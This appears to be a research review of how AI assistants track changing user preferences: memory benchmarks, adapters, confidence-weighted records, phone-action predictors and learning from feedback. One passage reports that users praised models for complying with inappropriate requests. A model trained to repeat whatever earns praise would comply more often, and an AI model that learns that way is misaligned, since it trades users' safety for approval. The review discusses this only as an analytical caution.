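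Even that small excess depends on which model wrote the conversations. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of wrong answers when OpenAI's o3 wrote them, 25.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 24.6% when Gemini 3 Flash did. The last two figures are about what we would expect if wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options.

*HorizonBench* also varied how clearly users expressed their preferences and how recently they had done so. The table shows average results for the 25 models. The first three rows use the same 981 questions, all with histories written by o3, and the last uses a separate set.

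| Condition | Accuracy, unchanged (%) | Accuracy, changed (%) | Wrong answers that chose the old preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 28.9 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| Preferences stated clearly | 29.0 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Preferences only hinted at | 28.6 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| Shorter history, preference expressed within the last 14 days | 31.4 | 25.7 | 47.7 |

The shorter histories helped the models only with unchanged preferences. They should have helped with changed ones too if the main problem were losing track of distant conversations. Clearer wording helped slightly with changed preferences, but more of the remaining errors then matched the old preference, perhaps because the clearer wording made it stand out as much as the new one.

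The models also didn't simply follow the more frequent preference, as a running average would. In o3's histories, they were right 20.8% of the time when the user had expressed the new preference more often than the old one, and 34.4% of the time when the old one was more common. In Gemini's histories, the difference was small and in the other direction.

### The effect of stating the change

A separate test used 200 of the questions and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It kept only the earlier conversations that were about the life event or expressed the old or new preference. One version also added a sentence in which the user said that her preference had changed after the event and what it was now.

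| Model | Full history (%) | Relevant conversations only (%) | Relevant conversations and the added sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5 | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5 | 58.0 | 69.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models weren't failing just because the evidence was hard to find. Adding a sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that avoided the words naming that preference worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words in the sentence to words in an answer. But Astra still got about half the questions wrong after the user had told it what she wanted, so noticing the change was only part of its difficulty.

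This test gives stronger evidence than the 25-model average that models keep choosing old preferences. Without the added sentence, Astra chose the old preference in 76 of its 146 wrong answers, and Argon did so in 47 of 84. Both shares are more than twice what they would be if the wrong answers were spread evenly. But cutting the history down to conversations about one preference may have made the models more likely to choose its old value.

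The results also show that memory systems can miss a relevant life event when they look up past messages by their similarity to the current question. A message about a promotion, for example, has little in common with a question about how someone likes to be comforted. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same amount of text at random would have found it for 22.1%.

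Taking notes didn't help either. When Astra and Argon answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations, accuracy fell to 21.5% for Astra and 42.0% for Argon, even though both had been told to record any preference that had changed and why.

### Interests that expire

*PersonaMem-v3* tests whether models drop an interest once it has passed, as when someone planning a cruise looks at ships every day for two weeks and never again. It uses more than a million records of 200 users' social media activity over 30 days. GPT-5.5 proposes up to three preferences that each informative action might indicate, then checks them against the rest of the user's history. Each explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, adds one point, and each implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and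 50 if it is implicit, but a short-term interest needs only three. Five likes on posts about takeaway while a user was ill could therefore establish a short-term interest but not a long-term preference.

*PersonaMem-v3* also sorts 1,554 sustained interests by how the user's engagement changed over the month:

- Reinforced (77%): the user keeps returning to the topic.
- Diminishing (13%): the user was interested, but engagement fades.
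- Emerging (8%): engagement grows into a new interest.
- Bursty (1%): engagement spikes briefly.

Besides the restriction to sustained interests, the way the data were made could have hidden many bursts. The 200 users are artificial, and their activity comes from *GISTBench* (2026). To protect privacy, *GISTBench* groups at least ten people who engaged with the same ten clusters of interests, pools and shuffles their activity, and draws from the pool at random to create each user.

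Suppose ten people each watch two cooking videos a day for a month, and one of them also watches 40 cruise videos in three days. An artificial user who receives a tenth of the pool will have about 60 cooking videos, as many as each real person, but only about four cruise videos. If all ten people plan cruises in different weeks, pooling may also make their separate, short-lived bursts of viewing look like one steady interest.

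The 30-day window also adds uncertainty, because an interest that lasts six weeks can look permanent. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often real people have passing interests, and an assistant shouldn't use it to decide whether a week of takeaway is likely to be an exception.

*PersonaMem-v3* gives models a new question from a user after one of the user's interests has ended, and another model judges whether the reply relied on the old interest. GPT-5.5 relied on it in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a written summary it had updated over time. Agents that searched the user's history files did so in 37% to 40%. The rate was highest, at 51.4%, when GPT-5.5 used Mem0, a memory product that stores short facts and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question. In typical failures, the reply centred on cruise planning or shipping a car after the user had finished with that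 task.

These rates have no chance baseline, because the models wrote their own replies. The closest equivalent is how often a model with no history would bring up the same topic, which should be rare for something as specific as shipping a car.

The written summary may have done best partly because it lost information. Each update removed or reworded about 14% of its lines, so some expired interests may have disappeared by accident. Such losses help when the only task is to drop an old interest. In *HorizonBench*, the model also had to work out what replaced the old preference, and taking notes made it less accurate.

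### Choosing what to do about an uncertain preference

An assistant that suspects a preference has changed can ask the user before deciding whether to abandon it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether models do this. They call a preference "established" if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, "uncertain" if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and "revised" if newer evidence has replaced it. In their example, a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

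They distinguish five strategies for the assistant's reply. If Ruth has said she prefers home cooking and then orders takeaway, the assistant could:

- exploit the recorded preference by planning another home-cooked dinner
- elicit information by asking what she would like
- confirm the preference by asking whether she still wants to cook
- hedge by suggesting both a recipe and a restaurant
- recalibrate by planning takeaway from now on.

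To find out which strategies people prefer, Dey and colleagues had three annotators choose a reply for each of 500 conversations in five languages. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to each strategy.

| State of the preference | Exploit | Elicit | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Uncertain | 8.5 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 9.5 |
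| Revised | 6.2 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 26.2 |

The annotators clearly rejected exploiting an uncertain or revised preference, but they had no strong favourite among the alternatives. Even after a revision, only about a quarter chose recalibrating, and many preferred asking first. They judged conversations written for the study, so the results don't show how many questions people would tolerate from their own assistant.

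Dey and colleagues used these choices to decide which strategies to accept in each state. For an established preference, they accepted only exploiting it. For an uncertain one, they accepted eliciting, confirming and hedging, and for a revised one they also accepted recalibrating. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and four small models, on simulated conversations with planned changes. In one test, the model picked one of four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In the other, it wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models identified the reply's main strategy.

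| State of the preference | Picked a suitable reply (%) | Wrote a suitable reply (%) | Random choice among the five strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90 | 83 | 20 |
| Uncertain | 82 | 37 | 60 |
| Revised | 84 | 48 | 80 |

Guessing would score 50% in the first test, so the models recognised suitable replies well. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how often a reply would be suitable if the model picked one of the five strategies at random. When preferences were uncertain or revised, the models' own replies were suitable much less often than that. The models exploited the recorded preference in 59% of replies when it was uncertain and 52% when it was revised.

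When Dey and colleagues specified which strategy to use, the models followed it on 95% of turns, so they could carry out the strategies but often chose the wrong one. But scoring each reply only by its main strategy may make the models look somewhat worse than they were. For example, a reply that suggests a savoury dish and then asks whether the user still prefers savoury food counts as exploiting if the suggestion dominates.

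### Prompting and training

Dey and colleagues tried five ways to improve the models' choices without retraining them. These included explaining when to use each strategy, asking the model to reason about the preference first, and supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences. None helped consistently. Giving examples worked best, but it made the models more cautious overall, which raised their score on revised preferences by 4.7% and lowered their score on established ones, where caution was unnecessary, by 3.4%. Supplying the accurate history made almost no difference.

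A simple classifier correctly identified whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised 80.5% of the time from the internal activity of four open models, compared with 33.3% by guessing. But suppressing or amplifying that signal had no significant effect on how well the models chose strategies. This suggests that the models represented the state of a preference without using it to decide what to do, though the experiment can't rule out that they used the information in some other way.

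Dey and colleagues then trained those four models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The basic score combined the choice of strategy, the quality of the reply and whether a simulated user accepted it. An improved version also used a classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity, the probability P(a) that it was about to use each strategy a. With Q(a) as the share of annotators who chose that strategy for a preference in the same state, the version subtracts a penalty of

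0.1 × Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

from the score. Suppose a preference is uncertain and the classifier gives exploiting a 60% probability and the other four strategies 10% each. The sum is then about 0.88 and the penalty 0.088. If all five strategies have a probability of 20%, the sum falls to 0.13 and the penalty to 0.013. The penalty therefore discourages the model from relying on exploitation even before it has finished its reply.

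Before training, the four models used a suitable strategy 48.0% of the time on average. Training on the basic score raised this to 55.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 65.5%. The models performed worse with users unlike those in training, but the penalty reduced this gap from 11.5 points to 6.5.

A model that hedged every time would score 0% on established preferences and 100% on the other two, which averages 66.7% if all three count equally. An average of 65.5% therefore doesn't by itself show that the models learned when to change strategy. The simulated user accepted 48.0% of replies with the penalty, up from 43.5% without it, which suggests some real but modest improvement.

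### Too little updating and too much

Models in these tests often kept acting on a preference after the evidence for it had weakened or disappeared. An assistant that decides Ruth prefers takeaway because she ordered it during a week of flu makes the opposite mistake by giving new evidence too much weight. A test that penalises only the first mistake can reward a system for forgetting faster, even if that makes the second mistake more common.

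A model could do well on *HorizonBench*'s changed preferences by assuming that every life event overturns the preferences related to it. By the benchmark's three-point threshold, about four in five of the events in the human study did not overturn related preferences. The model would lose marks on the questions about unchanged preferences, but none of the wrong answers to those questions is designed to represent a change the model has imagined. The results therefore can't show how many of the models' errors came from overreacting to life events.

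An assistant that acts on an expired preference is relying on outdated evidence, and it may also have mistaken a temporary need for a lasting preference. For example, it might record "prefers takeaway" while Ruth has flu and still be suggesting takeaway restaurants two months later. Forgetting faster would shorten the problem, but marking the entry as temporary could have prevented it.

The test by Dey and colleagues favours caution about old preferences, because it counts acting on an uncertain preference as an error even if the preference turns out not to have changed. If a model responded to Ruth's first takeaway by planning a home-cooked dinner for the next day without asking her, it would fail this test. That plan could still be the best response if most of her unexpected choices are one-offs and she dislikes being asked.

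The benchmark *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 simulated users more than 2,000 preferences, and adds, removes or modifies some of them between tasks such as ordering food or booking travel. The users' histories contain searches, orders and reviews as well as conversations, and some of these actions are irrelevant or misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning, scored 45.6% with the full history and 42.7% when it kept its own notes. These scores cover the whole task, including the use of booking and ordering tools, so they don't show whether the model failed by trusting a misleading action, missing a real change or making an unrelated mistake.

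All these tests measure how a model uses a history or notes about a person while its weights stay fixed. Even Dey and colleagues, who did train a model, taught it a general skill and didn't store any one user's preferences. A user adapter works differently, because each update starts from weights that earlier behaviour has already shifted. So a model that keeps following Ruth's old preferences when it reads her history could still adjust too much to her week of flu if a company trained an adapter on that week's orders.

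## Tests on the recorded histories of real people

Kim and Kim trained one adapter per person on texts that real people had written for their own purposes. Experimenters update a model on the earlier part of a recorded history like this, then compare its predictions with what the person did next. They don't have to invent a user's preferences or rely on simulated users, whose behaviour is scripted and tidy. But the history records only what people did, so experimenters can't use it to check what those people wanted.

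### Choosing which texts to learn from

Kim and Kim's system, SPRInG, learns from only some of a person's new texts. The score described earlier has a novelty part, log p_base − log p_adapter, which compares the plain model with the person's adapter, and a quality part, α log p_base. Both log-probabilities are averages per word, so short texts have no built-in advantage.

Suppose Ruth's assistant drafts her messages, using an adapter trained on the ones she has already sent. During her week of flu she sends a grocery list in her usual style and a fluent message ordering noodles. With α = 1, the value in the experiments, the scores might be:

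| Message | log p_base | log p_adapter | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual grocery list | −3.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Noodle order | −2.5 | −2.6 | 0.1 | −2.4 |

The adapter predicts the grocery list better than the plain model does, so there is little left to learn from the list. It predicts the noodle order no better than the plain model does, so that order scores higher. If Ruth had given up cooking for good that day, her first noodle order would have had the same score, because the formula doesn't include how often a pattern occurs or how long it lasts.

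SPRInG then updates the user in three steps:

1. It ranks the period's texts by score and keeps the top 30%. It starts from the previous period's adapter and trains it on those texts alone.
2. It scores the selected texts again with the updated adapter, along with any it saved earlier, and keeps up to 50 of the highest-scoring ones in a "replay buffer". These are the texts that the adapter still predicts badly. Despite the name, SPRInG never trains on the buffer, and uses it only to look up examples when it writes.
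3. When it writes something new, it searches the buffer for up to two texts that share enough words with the request. If it finds any, it predicts each next word twice, once with those texts in its input and once without, and averages the two sets of probabilities.

The averaging can give a single saved message a lot of influence. Suppose the assistant is drafting a message about dinner, and the adapter alone gives "soup" a probability of 0.7 and "noodles" 0.3. With the saved noodle order in its input, the same model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.45 and 0.55, so the assistant writes "noodles".

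### What the updates achieved

Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on 100 researchers with more than 500 papers each and 100 Amazon customers with more than 300 reviews each. They divided each person's texts by date into five periods. In each period after the first, they updated SPRInG on the earliest 90% of the texts and tested it on the remaining 10%. SPRInG wrote each paper's abstract from the title and keywords, and each review from a product description and a summary of the customer's opinion. The score, ROUGE-1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the result shares with what the person wrote.

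People's writing changed over time. Kim and Kim compared the difference between each person's first and last periods with the difference between random samples of the same person's texts. In abstracts, meaning changed by 7.1 times the random difference and topic by 1.9 times. In reviews, style changed by 4.3 times the random difference and star ratings by 2.7 times. Ratings come closest to measuring a preference, but a customer's ratings would also rise if she started buying better products. A researcher's abstracts may also change because he has new co-authors.

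SPRInG scored 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, while the best competing method for continual learning scored 0.337 and 0.312. Without personalisation, the model scored about 0.30 on both. For abstracts, the updated adapter alone raised the score to 0.324, and mixing in saved texts raised it to about 0.35. More than half of the improvement therefore came from looking up saved texts.

To find out whether choosing texts by score helped, Kim and Kim compared adapters trained on different selections, without the buffer:

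| Texts used for training | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

On abstracts, training on the highest-scoring texts gave an 8% better result than training on all of them. But a random 30% of the texts achieved half of that gain, and on reviews it did almost as well as the chosen texts. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of selection, because the figures for "all" are identical to those of a baseline that trains on the person's whole history in every period, including the old texts. Another baseline, which trains on all texts from the current period only, scored 0.319 on abstracts and 0.307 on reviews. Selection improves on that baseline by about 2%.

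### Does the score find lasting changes?

Kim and Kim describe the selected texts as signs of genuine change in a person's preferences. But selection can also increase the influence of fluent messages about a one-off event. If Ruth sends 100 messages in a period and five are takeaway orders, they make up 5% of her messages. If SPRInG selects all five, they make up about 17% of the 30 training texts. A lasting change would usually produce more messages than an illness and so have more effect on the training, but repetition does not raise a message's score.

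The fixed share is also a problem because SPRInG selects 30 of Ruth's 100 messages even if nothing about her changes during a period, and the novelty part of its score makes it more likely to pick the ones least like her previous writing. A system meant to detect change would need to be able to select no messages. Kim and Kim tried different shares and found that 50% worked best for people with shorter histories and 10% for people with longer ones, but each share was still fixed for everyone in the group.

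One of Kim and Kim's own tests weakens the claim that novelty identifies the useful texts. They tried several values of α, including infinity. That setting ignores novelty and selects texts only for quality, meaning their probability under the plain model. It scored 0.323 on abstracts and 0.313 on reviews, practically the same as before. Ignoring quality instead also barely changed the scores. Kim and Kim explain that novelty and quality tend to rise together in these data, so the choice of α matters little. But if the system does equally well without considering novelty, its results can't show that it succeeds by detecting changes in preference.

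Another test comes closer to Ruth's flu. For 20 researchers, Kim and Kim replaced the papers from the third and fourth periods with those of a different researcher, then switched back. The score in the last period was 0.346, compared with 0.349 for an uninterrupted history, so the long interruption did little lasting damage. However, SPRInG had trained on the original researcher's latest papers before this measurement, so the test shows that it can recover after new evidence but doesn't show that it ignores a passing episode. Ruth's assistant might have to plan several dinners before it had any new evidence.

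Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing noise and abrupt changes of topic could produce "false drift". They expect the small training share and the limits on retrieval to reduce the problem. A more direct test would be to insert a few fluent, one-off texts into a stable history, count how many SPRInG selects, and measure how well it predicts ordinary texts before it retrains.

### Written updates with levels of confidence

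SPRInG has no counterpart to the rule in *SAGER* that one interaction seldom overturns a long pattern. *SAGER* puts this rule into practice by giving every entry in a user's written record low, medium or high confidence. When the user chooses an item, a language model compares it with the items the user passed over and proposes changes in three steps:

- Reinforce: if the choice confirms an existing preference, its confidence rises by one level.
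- Discover: if the choice suggests a new preference, the model adds it with low confidence.
- Weaken: if the choice clearly contradicts a preference, its confidence falls by one level, but the entry stays in the record.

The system doesn't treat passing over an item as evidence of dislike, since the user may not have noticed it. It bases each recommendation on a summary of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn only from entries with medium or high confidence.

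Ruth's first takeaway order would add "takeaway" with low confidence, so it wouldn't appear in the summary. Her second could raise the confidence to medium, and then it would appear. If "home cooking" came from her earlier history with high confidence, it would have extra protection and probably stay in the summary too. Her orders from five nights of flu could still affect the assistant's recommendations.

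The experiments used histories from Goodreads (a site for readers), Yelp (reviews of local businesses), and Amazon (books, and films and television). In each test, the system received a written request and a list of ten items. The user had chosen one of the items, and the experimenters had picked the other nine at random. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the system ranked the user's choice first.

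| Version | Goodreads | Yelp | Films and TV | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemRec, an existing system without the record | 40.0 | 48.7 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| Record built from past counts, never updated | 43.0 | 50.2 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| Record rewritten in full at each update | 43.5 | 50.7 | 61.3 | 51.8 |
| Record updated entry by entry | 45.9 | 52.3 | 62.8 | 52.1 |

Updating the record entry by entry scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than rewriting it all at once on all four datasets. *SAGER* attributes this to rewriting from a single choice, which discards what the counts had established. Hwang and colleagues found a similar loss from repeated rewriting with one of their three models. But updating accounts for only part of the benefit over MemRec. A record that the system never updated provided about half of the gain on three of the four datasets, and a smaller share on books.

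Part of *SAGER*'s gain over MemRec may come from its ranking method rather than the record. *SAGER* asks the language model to rank the ten items against one another instead of scoring them separately. With separate scores, the full record still raised the result on Goodreads from 40.0% to 42.7%, but it made no difference on books.

The main results are also weak evidence about months of continual updating, because the experimenters froze each record after two rounds of updates before testing it. In a separate experiment they tried a third round, and the results got worse. The decline was largest for books, where the real choice ranked in the top three no more often than before any updates. *SAGER* suggests that the extra round weakened entries with little evidence behind them. If so, the rule protects well-established preferences better than recent ones, and even a cautious update can do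 harm when it runs too often on too little data.

### Predicting the next two minutes

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tried to learn from almost everything a person does on a phone, rather than only from books or reviews. They used screenshots from 20 adults in an earlier study who had used their phones for at least an hour every day. The 1.9 million screenshots cover about 1,800 hours of use over four weeks in March and April 2021.

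A model that reads images turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening an app or searching for a video. These descriptions contain errors. When the researchers tested the method on recordings of computer use, descriptions based on screenshots alone scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to descriptions written by people. Adding keystrokes and clicks raised the score to 0.70, but the phone data didn't include them.

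The predictor, called LongNAP, receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. An action lasts about 15 seconds on average, so it usually predicts the next two minutes. It first writes a short guess about what the person is doing and uses it to search a memory of earlier actions and guesses. It then revises the guess and writes its prediction. In one example, a researcher has just received reviews of a paper. LongNAP finds notes that he tends to share out work and prefers the messaging app Slack, and it predicts that he will check his experiments and then message his co-authors.

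LongNAP can learn without anyone labelling its answers, because its predictions can be checked against what the person does next. During training it makes four predictions at a time, and a language model scores each one from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did. Training makes higher-scoring reasoning and predictions more likely, and LongNAP stores the best piece of reasoning in memory.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. It scored 0.38 on average. The same base model scored 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning on the person's actions, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.27 when given examples from the person's past. The language model that scored the tests had also supplied the training signal, so LongNAP could have learned to make predictions that this model scores highly, whether or not they are more accurate.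 Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions by hand, and they preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its comparisons.

Most of LongNAP's predictions were still wrong. Only 17.1% scored at least 0.5, the level at which the main actions match but some details or their order may differ. Of its highest-confidence predictions, 25.9% reached that level, so an assistant that acted on them would still be wrong about three times in four.

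The score depends partly on how repetitive a person's life is. For a participant who used the phone almost entirely for online surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46, but Gemini scored 0.42 without any training on that person's data. For another, who looked at houses by day and moved among social media apps at night, LongNAP scored 0.39 and Gemini 0.24. LongNAP's larger lead in the second case is better evidence that it learned about the individual, even though its score was lower.

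For a subset of five people, removing the memory search lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.32, and training on the actions in shuffled order lowered it to 0.34, so the order of events carried useful information. A single model trained on ten people made predictions about five new people that were only 13% better than Gemini's.

None of these experiments updated LongNAP's weights continually. LongNAP trained on the same weeks of data many times, clearing its memory at the start of each pass, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. Shaikh and colleagues also built an online version, powerNAP, which labels new actions in the background, trains on each of them once and then discards the data, but never clears its memory. They released it as a demonstration that people can run on their own data, but they report no accuracy for it. LongNAP's results don't show how accurate powerNAP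 is, because learning from a single pass is harder than learning from many. Shaikh and colleagues also don't describe a rule for removing old guesses from memory. If powerNAP recorded during Ruth's flu that she prefers takeaway, it might retrieve that note months later.

### Follow-up messages as corrections

People who talk to a chatbot often say what was wrong with its answer, whereas phone users rarely explain why they closed an app. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this kind of feedback in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The WildChat conversations came from people who let researchers keep them in return for free use of GPT models, and the LMSYS conversations came from people trying out and comparing chatbots.

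Researchers labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations. They counted a message as feedback if the user praised the answer, rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction or asked for missing information. The first follow-up contained feedback in 30 of 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, and so did 85 of the 86 follow-ups after the fourth message. Users rarely praised the answer.

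Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found less feedback in the same collection. A language model sorted every message in WildChat and classed 26.5% as new attempts with feedback, or about 36% of the messages that followed each conversation's first. The definitions explain some of the gap, since Jin and colleagues count a heavily reworded request as a new request, whereas Liu and colleagues count rephrasing as feedback. Automatic sorting is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to separate praise, criticism and messages with no feedback, it agreed with their labels only 55% of the time.

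A message correctly identified as praise or criticism can still mislead. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. A system that learned to repeat whatever users praised would comply with such requests more often. Criticism can also be ambiguous. If someone asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", the first answer may have been careless, or the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the chart.

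Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of criticism helps a model improve. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers to replace ones that users had criticised. For one set, it saw only the original request, and for the other, it also saw the old answer and the user's criticism. They trained two small models on each set. The table shows the scores after training on the answers written without the criticism, then the scores after training on those written with it.

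| Conversations and model | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the criticism helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the harder requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. This resembles the problem with Ruth's takeaway, because training can turn a user's request for more detail in one answer into a general habit of adding detail.

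### Reinforcement learning from fixed conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had more success with similar data. They used WildChat to train Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. Both rely on a written summary of each user's preferences, which they call a "persona".

In the first method, the model rewrites an answer that a user has criticised, and training with direct preference optimisation makes the rewrite more probable than the original. In the second, which needs no criticism, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rates how well each one suits the request and the persona. Training then favours the highest-rated answer over the lowest-rated. Under both methods, all users share the same trained weights, and only the persona in the model's input is specific to each user.

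Both methods beat the comparison systems at personalisation and at following instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answer quality, the method using reward scores won 77.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Jin and colleagues also report that rewriting raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated and pointed to the step where a solution went wrong, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to reason better from real users' messages.

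Several differences could explain why Jin and colleagues got better results than Liu and colleagues:

- They filtered the data. They discarded a rewrite if the reward model, taking the persona into account, scored it below the original, and they report that filtering for quality was essential. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that raw feedback is noisy.
- They trained on pairs of answers, so the model could learn what distinguished the better one from the worse. Liu and colleagues mainly trained their models to imitate the new answers. Jin and colleagues found that imitation worked less well in their experiments too.
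- Their model had the persona as well as the latest message, which could help it tell a regular preference from a single request.
- Their model rewrote its own answers. In the other study, a stronger model wrote the new answers, and these were already so much better than the originals that the criticism had less to add.

The studies also used different models and tests, so they don't show how much each difference mattered.

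The filter keeps a correction only if the reward model scores the rewrite higher than the original. If the reward model gives too little weight to what an unusual user wants, the filter may discard the corrections that are most informative about her preferences.

Jin and colleagues describe learning from continual interaction, but the conversations they used were fixed before training began. They kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's model. A complaint in their data may therefore follow a reply that the user never saw. In one method, described as "online" training, the model keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. No user responded to the updated model, so the experiment couldn't show whether the updates changed what people asked for or approved of, which is a direct concern with live retraining.

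### What a correct prediction leaves out

SPRInG, *SAGER* and LongNAP all score an output as correct when it matches what the person did. This is a fair way to check whether a model has learned anything about someone, and it is harder to pass by accident than a test in which a language model judges the answers. But it measures the wrong thing if the aim is to serve preferences the person endorses. For example, Ruth's takeaway orders are equally predictable whether they comfort her or she regrets them.

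Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want a model that helps him procrastinate. They also built a simple assistant, SleepWalk, which passes LongNAP's predictions to a program that can operate a computer. If LongNAP correctly predicted that the procrastinator was about to watch videos instead of working, SleepWalk could open the videos for him. More accurate predictions would make SleepWalk better at helping him do things he wishes he didn't do.

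A test on a recorded history also can't credit an assistant for help that would have changed what happened. Suppose an assistant would have offered Ruth her own soup on the fifth night of flu, and she would have gladly accepted. The record shows that she ordered noodles, so the test marks that assistant wrong and would give full marks to one that planned noodles.

The results also depend on when the system is tested. If Ruth is still ill on the sixth night, a system that now always predicts takeaway will probably be right. A month later, when she is back to cooking on 80% of nights, the same prediction would be right only 20% of the time. Kim and Kim tested each update on texts from the end of the same period, so their results favour a system that follows recent behaviour, whether or not that behaviour lasts. The LongNAP test was harder because it left a week between training and testing,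 but Ruth's flu lasted about a week, so a gap that short may not distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one.

Experimenters could use the same histories to test how long an update stays accurate, by freezing the model after each update and scoring its predictions of the person's behaviour one, three and six months later. If an update had treated the effects of an illness as a new preference, the model's score would start high and fall once the person recovered. The test would distinguish lasting patterns from temporary ones, but not preferences the person endorses from habits they want to break. If Ruth had been trying for years to stop snacking at midnight, a model that predicted she would continue would score well at every date.

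## Studies in which people judge a model of themselves

A recorded history contains Ruth's five takeaway orders but not her opinion of them. She can reject the note "prefers takeaway" if the assistant shows it to her, or turn down the noodles it plans for her once she is well. Researchers need to collect judgements of both the note and the plan, because a statement about Ruth can be true and still be a poor reason to do something for her.

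### Turning screenshots into statements

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford and Microsoft that infers things about people from what is on their screens. The resulting General User Model, or GUM, is a written record of what a person knows, believes, prefers and is currently doing, which the person can read and edit. LongNAP, a later system with the same lead author, instead predicts a person's next actions.

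When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that reads images describes what is on the screen and what the user did. The description then goes through four steps:

1. Audit: a language model looks up what the record contains about the user's habits of sharing information. It then works out what kind of data the screen shows, whom the data concern and whether the user would want the system to have them. If the user is typing a banking password, the system should discard the description.
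2. Propose: the model explains what the description suggests about the user, then writes a statement such as "User is invited to friend's wedding". It gives the statement a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a decay score for how quickly it will go out of date.
3. Retrieve: a word search finds related statements already in the record, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates. A language model labels each one identical, similar or unrelated.
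4. Revise: the model reads the old and new statements with their evidence, then rewrites them and their scores. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays in the record, but searches no longer return it by default.

In one example, the record contains the statement that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. A new statement is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6. The revised statement, with a confidence of 10, is that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes". Ruth's five takeaway orders could raise a statement's confidence in the same way.

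The decay score gives each statement its own forgetting rate. When the system searches the record, it multiplies a statement's relevance by e^(−2αt), where t is the statement's age in days and α is its decay score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "likes cooking at home" has α = 0.1 and "is ordering takeaway while ill" has α = 0.6. After a week, the first keeps about 25% of its weight and the second about 0.02%. This is more flexible than a single rate, but the language model has to identify temporary circumstances when it writes the statement. If it writes "prefers takeaway" with α = 0.1, the mistake fades as slowly as "likes cooking at home". The paper is also inconsistent about the scale. One example gives "is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0 because it should fade slowly, but under the formula a high score makes a statement fade quickly.

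### How accurate the statements were

Eighteen people, most recruited at a university, let the system process their last 200 emails in order. Each then judged whether 30 statements were true, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions.

| Version | True statements (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76 | 0.17 |
| Without retrieval | 73 | 0.36 |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74 | No confidence scores |

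The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but participants preferred the full system's statements. These won 62% of direct comparisons, while statements from the simpler versions won 46% and 42%.

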